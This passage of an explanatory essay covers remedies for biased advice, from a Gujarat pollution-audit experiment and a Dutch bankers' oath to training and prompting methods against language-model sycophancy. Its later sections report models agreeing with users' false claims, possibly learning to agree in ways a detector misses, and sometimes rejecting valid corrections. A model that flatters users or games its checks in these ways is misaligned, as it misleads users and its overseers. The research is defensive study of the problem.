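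Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside firm audit them every year. The firm visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Before the experiment, each plant picked its own auditor and could make payment depend on a good report, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Formal rules limited a firm to three consecutive years of auditing the same plant and allowed the regulator to ban firms that filed false reports.

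Prices suggest many auditors weren't doing the work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants that hired their own auditor paid 24,000 on average. Sampling and testing at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years they changed the rules for a randomly chosen half:

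- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

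Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors did not know this might happen. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates and rounded.

| | According to the auditor | According to the re-check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
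| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Where plants chose the auditor, about three readings in ten falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80 percent, but some false reporting remained. For airborne dust, assigned auditors still reported 39 percent of readings in the range just under the limit, while the re-checks found only 14 percent there.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the assigned auditors were not simply better. Nine firms did so in the first year and fifteen in the second.

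### Were the auditors biased or lying?

Most of the false readings look invented. At plants that hired their own auditor, 73 percent of the dust readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. In the re-checks, 59 percent of plants were over the limit.

The re-checks also found more plants far below the limit than the auditors had reported. An auditor who unconsciously favored his client would not make a clean plant look dirtier than it was. But one who never took a sample might well write down a number safely below the limit yet not low enough to attract attention, whatever the plant emitted.

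Some of the difference might be innocent, because auditors arranged their visits in advance while the colleges turned up unannounced. A plant could have run its filters properly on the day of the audit, which would make an honest auditor's reading lower than the re-check. But it is hard to see how this would put so many plants just under the limit, because emissions vary from hour to hour and a plant can't control them precisely.

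### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants with assigned auditors polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution rather than air pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose (by 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance), because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. It makes sense that the dirtiest plants responded most, since an honest report put them at much greater risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power and water in less than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

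The size of the drop depends on a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are real because those plants had long records of violations.

### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment can't show the effect of each change separately, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The researchers say that the sample was too small to test the changes one at a time, and that some would probably fail alone. Auditors who got higher pay without re-checks could keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with re-checks. And if the researchers had assigned auditors without fixing the fee, an auditor could have charged a plant as much as the plant would pay to avoid a bad report.

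The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so attributing the jump to the bonus assumes that nothing else changed at the start of that year.

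Re-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. Firms that had recently been re-checked became more accurate at the plants that hired them directly, presumably because they realized they could be re-checked there too.

### Costs, and what India adopted

The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cost leaves out some of what plants spent to cut pollution. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges could start colluding with the auditors.

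The same reform might cost much more elsewhere. A pollution auditor can learn what he needs in a day at the plant, but a financial auditor may take a long time to understand a large company's books, and yearly random assignment would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such audits. Re-checks are also cheap only when there is something to measure. If a second accountant disagreed with the first about a doubtful figure, it would show that the question was difficult, but not necessarily that the first was biased.

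Gujarat's regulator changed its system in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong. The regulator also adopted a predetermined fee, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. They also require random assignment, and they bar auditors from reviewing their own work or taking gifts from a plant. But they leave the size of the fee and how auditors receive it to later guidelines, and they don't link pay to accuracy. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Law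 and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the four changes depend on each other, adopting one of them may achieve much less than the experiment did.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Suppose a plant offers an auditor 15,000 rupees for a false report, and there is a 20 percent chance of a re-check. He gains on average unless getting caught costs him more than 75,000 rupees (15,000 divided by 0.2). A regulator can deter him by raising either the penalty or the chance of a re-check. An appeal to his conscience could also work, since he knows he would be lying.

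Suppose another auditor takes a high reading, and the plant manager says the boiler was running unusually hard that morning. The auditor finds this reasonable, takes a second sample in the afternoon and reports the lower figure. He does not think he has lied, so neither a larger fine nor an appeal to his conscience gives him any particular reason to distrust the manager's explanation.

For an auditor whose bias is unintended, it makes more sense to change the conditions in which he judges. The regulator can choose and pay him, so that he isn't working for the plant. For some kinds of advice, someone can hide the client's identity. He can also review the evidence differently, as the students did when they listed the weaknesses of their own case.

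A re-check can help with both auditors. The researchers in Gujarat applied their accuracy formula to each auditor's first-year readings before they used it to set anyone's pay. An auditor who sincerely thought his readings were fair could see how far off they were. The agents who valued E-Settle had no such information and badly underestimated their own bias.

The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that changing who hires and pays auditors, and checking their work, can lead to honest reporting. It is weaker evidence about sincere bias, because so much of the false reporting seems to have been deliberate. Random assignment should reduce sincere bias too, since it removes the relationship that puts the auditor on the client's side, but the researchers could not measure this separately.

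### The Dutch bankers' oath

Asking advisors to be honest is much cheaper. Since 2015 every employee in the Dutch financial sector has had to take an oath that includes a promise to put the customer's interests at the center. About 87,000 bank employees have taken it. A disciplinary body can punish people who break it, but it ruled in only 59 cases between 2016 and 2019.

*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2021) tested whether reminding advisors of the oath improves their advice. The study sent 51 trained customers to 201 branches of two large banks. Each customer asked to borrow €8,000 for a car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings that they had no plans to use. A Dutch budgeting institute recommends that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could have paid for the car from savings and avoided the interest.

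At a third of the branches, the customer first said he had heard about the bankers' oath and asked what it was for. At another third, he complained that his own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this one protected its customers' interests. He asked the remaining advisors neither question. Afterwards, the customer rated how strongly the advisor had recommended the loan and the savings, each from 0 to 6.

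| Stronger recommendation (number of advisors) | No question | Question about the oath | Question about customers' interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan | 31 | 20 | 24 |
| Neither | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| The savings | 33 | 35 | 35 |

The question about the oath reduced the share of advisors who favored the loan from 46 to 30 percent, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.036). The other question had no significant effect. Weitzel and Kirchler take this as a sign that the oath stands for more than a general concern for customers. That seems premature, because the difference between the two questions is only four advisors out of 67, and a question about the oath might have been more surprising.

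The table also shows that most of the advisors who stopped favoring the loan became neutral. Only two more recommended using the savings, which was the better advice, and the average strength of the recommendations barely changed. An advisor who had knowingly given worse advice for the bank's sake would presumably give the better advice when his conscience troubled him. Moving to neutral looks more like caution, perhaps because some advisors thought a customer who asked about the oath was likely to complain.

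All of these advisors had already sworn the oath, and nearly half still favored the loan when nobody reminded them of it. The study doesn't show what they would have done without swearing it, so it tests reminders and provides little evidence about oaths. It also surveyed 122 Dutch regulators and policy experts, who predicted that both questions would work and that 63 percent of advisors would favor the loan without either question. Members of the public guessed 45 percent, which was almost exactly right.

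The Netherlands had banned commissions for financial advisors in 2013, so these advisors were not favoring loans to earn a commission. The bank still profited from the loan, though. In *Financial advisors' conflicts of interest may merely be shifted*, Schaub and Straumann (2023) argue more generally that advisors have to serve their employer as well as their client. Removing one kind of payment leaves that conflict in place, whereas the assigned auditors in Gujarat had no reason to care whether the plant did well.

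### Moral reminders that did not hold up

*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) reports an experiment that prompted much of the interest in reminders. Participants solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores, so they could easily cheat. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments seemed to cheat less than those who had tried to recall ten books they had read.

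Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) organized a replication, with 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants in the main analysis. Among people who could cheat, those who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than those who had recalled books, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original effect. The uncertainty ranges from 0.09 fewer puzzles to 0.31 more, so a reduction in cheating as large as the original is very unlikely.

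In a related study, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign an honesty statement at the top instead of the bottom. The change was cheap to make, and governments and companies took an interest in it. In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, which reported that larger experiments did not reproduce the effect. The next year the blog Data Colada presented evidence that someone had fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment on the mileage customers reported to a car insurer. The journal then retracted the 2012 paper.

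These failures matter because the experiments tested reminders under conditions that should have favored them. People who overstate their puzzle scores know what they are doing and can choose to stop. If an appeal to morality doesn't change their behavior, it seems unlikely to change the report of an auditor who sees nothing wrong with it.

The Dutch result may not be a fluke, though. The advisors had made a specific promise, and the person it was meant to protect asked them about it. They had to answer aloud before they heard about the loan. This is much more direct than recalling the Commandments for an experimenter. The timing might also explain why the question worked better than the neutrality reminder that Spamann's law students saw after they had argued their case. But an earlier study by Job Harms, which Weitzel and Kirchler cite, found that an ethics training program at a Dutch bank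 had no effect on the advice customers got. Plausibly, exhortation can work when it is specific, comes at the right moment and concerns something the advisor knows he is doing.

### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure tells the client about the conflict without removing it, so that the client can discount the advice. It is popular with regulators because it does not require changing how anyone is paid. The 2000 US rule on publishing auditors' fees relied on this idea.

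Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosing conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars and earned money for accuracy. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but each got a suggestion from an advisor who could look closely. Some advisors earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisors were paid for high guesses knew about that incentive, and the rest didn't.

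Advisors paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they guessed less accurately and earned less than guessers who did not know.

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisors might exaggerate more after a disclosure. An advisor may exaggerate to compensate because he expects the client to discount his figure, or he may feel freer to exaggerate because the client has been warned. Either way, these advisors were adjusting their advice at least half-knowingly. An advisor who sincerely believes his figure has no obvious reason to raise it after a disclosure, but his client still has to decide how much to subtract, and most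 clients have no way of knowing.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisors choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, a choice that Cain and colleagues' advisors did not have. More advisors turned the conflict down when they would have to disclose it, so that they could truthfully tell clients they had none. Sah (2019) also found that disclosure can reduce bias where the professional norm is to put the client first, apparently because it reminds advisors of that norm.

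Disclosure can work by changing what the advisor decides to do beforehand, but it is less reliable at helping clients correct for biased advice. This fits the Indian insurance agents, who could avoid the disclosure by switching products and still earn a high commission.

### Hiding the client from the expert

An expert who doesn't know which side has hired her cannot favor it, even unintentionally. The law professor Christopher Robertson has proposed that an intermediary choose an expert and send her the case file without naming the client. The client's lawyer would see her opinion and decide whether to use it in court.

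In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested the idea on mock jurors in a simulated medical malpractice trial. The jurors found a blinded expert more credible than an ordinary one, and having a blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of winning. Lawyers with a good case therefore have a reason to pay for a blind opinion even if no court requires it.

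But the experiment measured how jurors react, so it does not show that blinded experts are more accurate. Murrie and colleagues' results suggest that blinding would remove experts' lean toward the client but not their other disagreements, so a court might mistake a blind opinion for a correct one.

Blinding also doesn't stop a lawyer from ordering five blind opinions and using only the one she likes, unless the rules require her to disclose the other four. Paying an intermediary adds to the cost, and the expert can't ask the lawyer about the file. In some cases the expert would soon find out who hired her. For example, an offender she interviews in a state hospital may well tell her.

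A financial auditor has to know which company's books he is reading, but accounting firms could send a disputed question, such as when to count membership fees as income, to a colleague who does not know the client or which answer it prefers. Nobody seems to have tested this on working auditors. The colleague's answer would probably have to be binding, unlike the advice Arthur Andersen's standards group gave on Enron.

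## Changing the training signal or instructing the model

The reform in Gujarat changed what auditors were paid for. A developer can do something similar to a model by changing what its training rewards. Two easier options also resemble remedies for people. The developer can hide the user's opinion from the model, much as a court might hide the client's identity from an expert, or instruct the model not to flatter.

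### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, preference training multiplies the odds that a model agrees with a false claim by m1/m0, where m1 and m0 are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. To cancel this, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of every agreeing answer. This multiplies m1 by e^(−βλ), so the odds stay where they were when m1 × e^(−βλ) = m0. Solving for the penalty gives:

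λ = ln(m1/m0) / β

If m1 is no larger than m0, training would not increase agreement anyway, and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 1, corrections scored 0, and training with a β of 1 raised agreement from 30 to 54 percent. The formula gives a penalty of 1 for agreeing, which keeps agreement at 30 percent. The penalty also depends on β, which measures how strongly the developer optimizes. If a tenth of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0, the penalty is about 0.37 for a β of 0.1. For a β of 1 it is zero, because the few excellent corrections reduce agreement without a penalty.

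Developers could also stop agreement from rising by skipping preference training, but they would lose its benefits. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree with a false claim no more often than the model did before training, the one trained with the penalty is closest to what ordinary preference training would produce. Every agreeing answer loses the same number of points, so a clear correction still outscores a muddled one by as much as before.

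Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too many resources, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. This keeps average agreement unchanged, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They credit Papadatos and Freedman (2024) with testing the general idea. Those researchers reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and picking the highest-scoring of several answers.

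Detecting agreement is the hard part. The developer has to know which of the users' claims are false and whether an answer endorses them. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another model as a judge, or a classifier trained on examples or on the model's activations. But people often imply a belief instead of stating it, and a mild endorsement can look neutral. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

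The penalty also reduces agreement only to its level before preference training, when the three models Yang and colleagues tested already gave way to more than half of rebuttals.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Developers can also add fine-tuning examples that discourage deference. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, built such examples from existing datasets of labeled text. If a dataset labels the sentence "this movie is great" as positive, the claim that the sentence is positive is true and the claim that it is negative is false. The researchers invented a user, such as a linguistics professor, who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The correct answer depended only on the claim, so the user's opinion did not help predict it.

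The researchers first asked the model about each claim without mentioning the professor, and dropped the claims it got wrong. A model that cannot tell whether a claim is true cannot learn that the claim's truth is separate from anyone's opinion of it, and may learn to answer at random. When the researchers skipped this step, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically.

"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" reports tests of four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user's opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums nearly every time. When the user agreed with a sum, the models tended to agree too. After extra training on synthetic data, which contained no arithmetic, the larger models rejected the sums almost perfectly whatever the user thought, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with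 every false sum. On questions of politics, philosophy and research that had no correct answer, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10 percent less often.

The arithmetic test is easy, and the users in it were always wrong, so a model that had learned never to trust a user would also pass.

### Training a model to answer alike with and without the cue

Wei and colleagues needed to know the correct answers. Consistency training doesn't, because the target is the model's own answer to the same question without the user's opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions at Google DeepMind:

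- **Training on outputs.** The model answers a plain question. The researchers add a cue, such as a user who says he likes answer A, and fine-tune the model to give its original answer anyway. James Chua and colleagues developed this method.
- **Training on activations.** The researchers train the model so that its activations on the question with the cue resemble those on the plain question. They compare only the text after the cue, which is the same in both versions.

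The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test. The last column roughly estimates how often it would do so if the suggestion had no effect. The estimate uses each model's error rate on the questions without a suggestion and assumes that errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

| Model | Before | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations | If the suggestion had no effect |
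|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% | 97% |

By this estimate, training on outputs removed 30 to 45 percent of the suggestion's effect and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most about one point. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90 to 66 percent, so it matters that the answers come from the model itself.

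They also tried preference training, with the answer to the plain question as the preferred response and the answer to the question with the cue as the rejected one. This was the best method for the smallest model, which reached 72 percent, but Gemini fell from 86 to 73 percent.

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without a cue. If it doesn't, the training can spread the bad behavior. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that Africa and Mani applied several versions of the training to models that were already sycophantic and made them more sycophantic.

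Gupta and colleagues compared four versions of consistency training on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Irpan and colleagues had already tested two of them. The third matched the models' patterns of attention, meaning which parts of the text they draw on at each step. The fourth, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewarded a model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it.

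All four methods reduced how often the models followed wrong suggestions. On Gemma, training on outputs and rate matching removed at least three quarters of the effect, and the other two methods removed about half. But the researchers had placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the effect. Varying the cue's position while training on outputs fixed this, but for Llama it halved the benefit when the cue came first.

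### Models that reject correct corrections

Gupta and colleagues also tested questions that the models had gotten wrong, where a correct suggestion would help. Before training, the models followed suggestions on more than half of these questions, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Across the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

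This follows from the training goal, which a model meets best by ignoring the cue. The tests in the original papers could not reveal the problem because they used only wrong suggestions. The sycophancy test in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) has the same limitation.

Ignoring a correct suggestion is not clearly a fault when the user gives no reason for it, because the weight an unexplained opinion deserves depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives its own answer a 40 percent chance, the user's suggestion 30 percent, and the other two answers 15 percent each. If users are right 70 percent of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the wrong options, the suggested answer's chance should rise to 75 percent. If they are right only 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing,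 it should stay at 30 percent.

The suggestions in Gupta and colleagues' training data were right about 20 percent of the time. A model that based its trust in users on these data would ignore their opinions. The researchers tried to correct for this by training on the right answer when the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the model's resistance to wrong suggestions.

Other training methods also have the side effect of making models reject correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples meant to reduce sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method also resisted wrong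 suggestions, but they accepted 65 to 80 percent of the right ones.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish between a model giving in to please the user and a model changing its answer because the user supplied useful evidence. They argue that researchers should measure the two separately, because reducing the first can impair the second. It may be sensible for a model to ignore a user's bare guess, but it is not sensible to ignore a relevant document.

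Rejecting a good hint doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.1 wrong and valid hints for 500 mathematics problems. With standard self-checking methods, the model accepted every valid hint but still followed about 8 to 11 percent of the wrong ones. With a stricter check, it rejected all the wrong hints and 12 percent of the valid ones. When it rejected a valid hint, it solved the problem from scratch, which mainly added computation. Solving from scratch is less useful when the user knows something the model can't work out, such as his own symptoms.

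### Hiding the user's opinion

The simplest way to keep a user's opinion from biasing the answer is to leave it out. The larger models in Wei and colleagues' study answered nearly every sum correctly when the user expressed no opinion. Irpan and colleagues simulated hiding the cue by replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations on the prompt with those from the question alone. The model's rate of avoiding the wrong suggestion rose from 49 to 86 percent, almost exactly what we would expect if it had never seen the suggestion.

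Users can leave their opinions out of a prompt. For example, someone who wants to know whether fixing a van's brakes counts as a capital investment can ask that without mentioning what he or his brother thinks. Rewording can help even when the opinion has to stay in the prompt. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found that models were more sycophantic when a user gave them feedback in conversation than when the prompt presented an evaluation task. A user could therefore ask the model to assess two positions without saying which is his.

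Rephrasing a statement as a question doesn't always hide the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, examines questions like its title, which also reveal the answer the user hopes for.

Hiding the cue resembles blinding an expert, but it is easier to do late. Blinding has to happen before the expert reads the file, because she cannot forget who hired her. A user who has already revealed his opinion can start a new conversation, provided that the assistant doesn't store memories of him. Blinding an expert also removes little that she needs, since she learns almost nothing about the offender from knowing who pays her. A user's message, however, often mixes opinions with facts, so a program that deletes his opinion about the van might also delete the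 fact that it got a new engine, which should affect the answer.

Neither remedy corrects the mistakes that remain. Gemma 2 2B got 39 percent of the plain questions wrong.

### Instructing the model not to flatter

An instruction tells the model how to treat the user's message without changing the message. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues used a mild instruction, which told the model to avoid being overly agreeable, and a stronger one, which told it to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". The stronger one also told the model not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back.

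General instructions like these often have modest measured benefits. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested one on Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek, using questions based on online searches and users with mistaken beliefs. The instruction reduced shifts from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But it also led some models to give uncertain answers to questions they had answered correctly despite the user's mistaken belief. When the models did not reason first, this happened to about 21 percent of these correct answers from Doubao and 22 percent from DeepSeek. Qwen was much less affected, and reasoning reduced the problem in all three.

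*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes depends on how much a model may write before it answers. If it can reason first, even an objection that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistake. Gupta and colleagues' models had to answer with a single letter, so they may have looked less able to correct themselves than they would in an ordinary conversation.

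#### Longer conversations

*FIGS* tested longer conversations by having a model play the user in 500 invented scenarios, sending five messages in each and adapting to the assistant's replies. In one example, a colleague has missed a deadline, and the user wants help accusing him of doing it deliberately. To pass, the assistant must keep to the evidence and change its view if the user later produces a message in which the colleague admits it. A judge model scores this separately from whether the assistant acknowledges the user's frustration.

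Under sustained pressure, the eight models tested tended to give in to the user. When instructed to prioritize accuracy, they tended to become cold and dismissive instead. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that made another model fail, so these conversations were harder than average. Each conversation got one overall score, so the results don't show how many replies it takes for an instruction to stop working.

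An instruction at the start may lose influence as the conversation gets longer, as the user profiles did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. One solution is to repeat the instruction. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) put a sentence before each of the user's follow-up messages, telling the model, for example, to be skeptical of information directly from the user. Over many exchanges, though, a sentence like that could also make the model skeptical of things only the user can know.

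### Why an instruction may do more than a reminder

Spamann's reminder to be neutral made little difference to his law students, but asking Maier and colleagues' open models to act as independent travel advisors more than halved their sponsored recommendations. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and measures differed and the chatbots had an explicit sponsor to ignore.

There are some reasons to expect a model to respond differently from the students. The students had already built their arguments when they read the reminder, whereas a model processes the instruction together with the question and works out its answer again each time. Supervised fine-tuning has also trained it to follow instructions. It often has the right answer available, since it gives that answer when the prompt omits the user's opinion.

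But an instruction works only if the model can tell from it what to do differently. The most effective request to the travel chatbots specified how to choose a flight. Asking for accuracy is vaguer, and it did not stop mistaken users from influencing Shapira and colleagues' models. If a model treats the user's belief as good evidence, telling it to be accurate is like asking an auditor to be honest when he doesn't know he is biased.

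Instructions can also backfire, as they did with GPT-5.1 on the travel site. OpenAI's edit to ChatGPT's system prompt was not enough to fix GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Why one training stage is not enough

Instructing a model or hiding cues from it does not change the trained model. Consistency training does, but it may leave much of the cause of cue-induced errors in place. Gupta and colleagues studied a small set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that transmit a cue to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the cue corrected 60 to 91 percent of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. The training seems to have weakened the heads' effect on the answer, but the models still used them.

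According to the same group's earlier work, these heads already exist after pretraining. That fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models defer to a claim in the prompt, while the habit of dropping an answer when the user objects mostly appears later. Changing only the preference data would therefore leave the first kind of deference in place and might not remove much of the second.

Cleaning the data at one stage may not be enough either. Blank and colleagues found that preference pairs without visible flattery can teach a model to defer, and *FIGS* cites a study by Engels and Nanda that found the same problem with carefully filtered supervised fine-tuning data. Later training can also weaken an earlier remedy. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions for another 125 steps, all of them followed cues more often, including the original models, which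 had received no consistency training.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the data for pretraining and instruction tuning. Some examples of deference should stay, because a model should give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Better data would include both people who are right and people who are wrong, with evidence that lets the model tell them apart. In supervised fine-tuning, developers could include conversations in which the assistant keeps a correct answer and others in which it accepts a good correction. In preference training, they could reward correct answers whether or not the user agrees, and choose pairs of responses whose writers are about equally likely to defer.

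Some evidence already exists for the last stage. In work cited by Gupta and colleagues, Qian Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Their models still did well when the cue was right. Testing the whole approach would require retraining an open model such as OLMo 3 with changes at each stage, first separately and then together.
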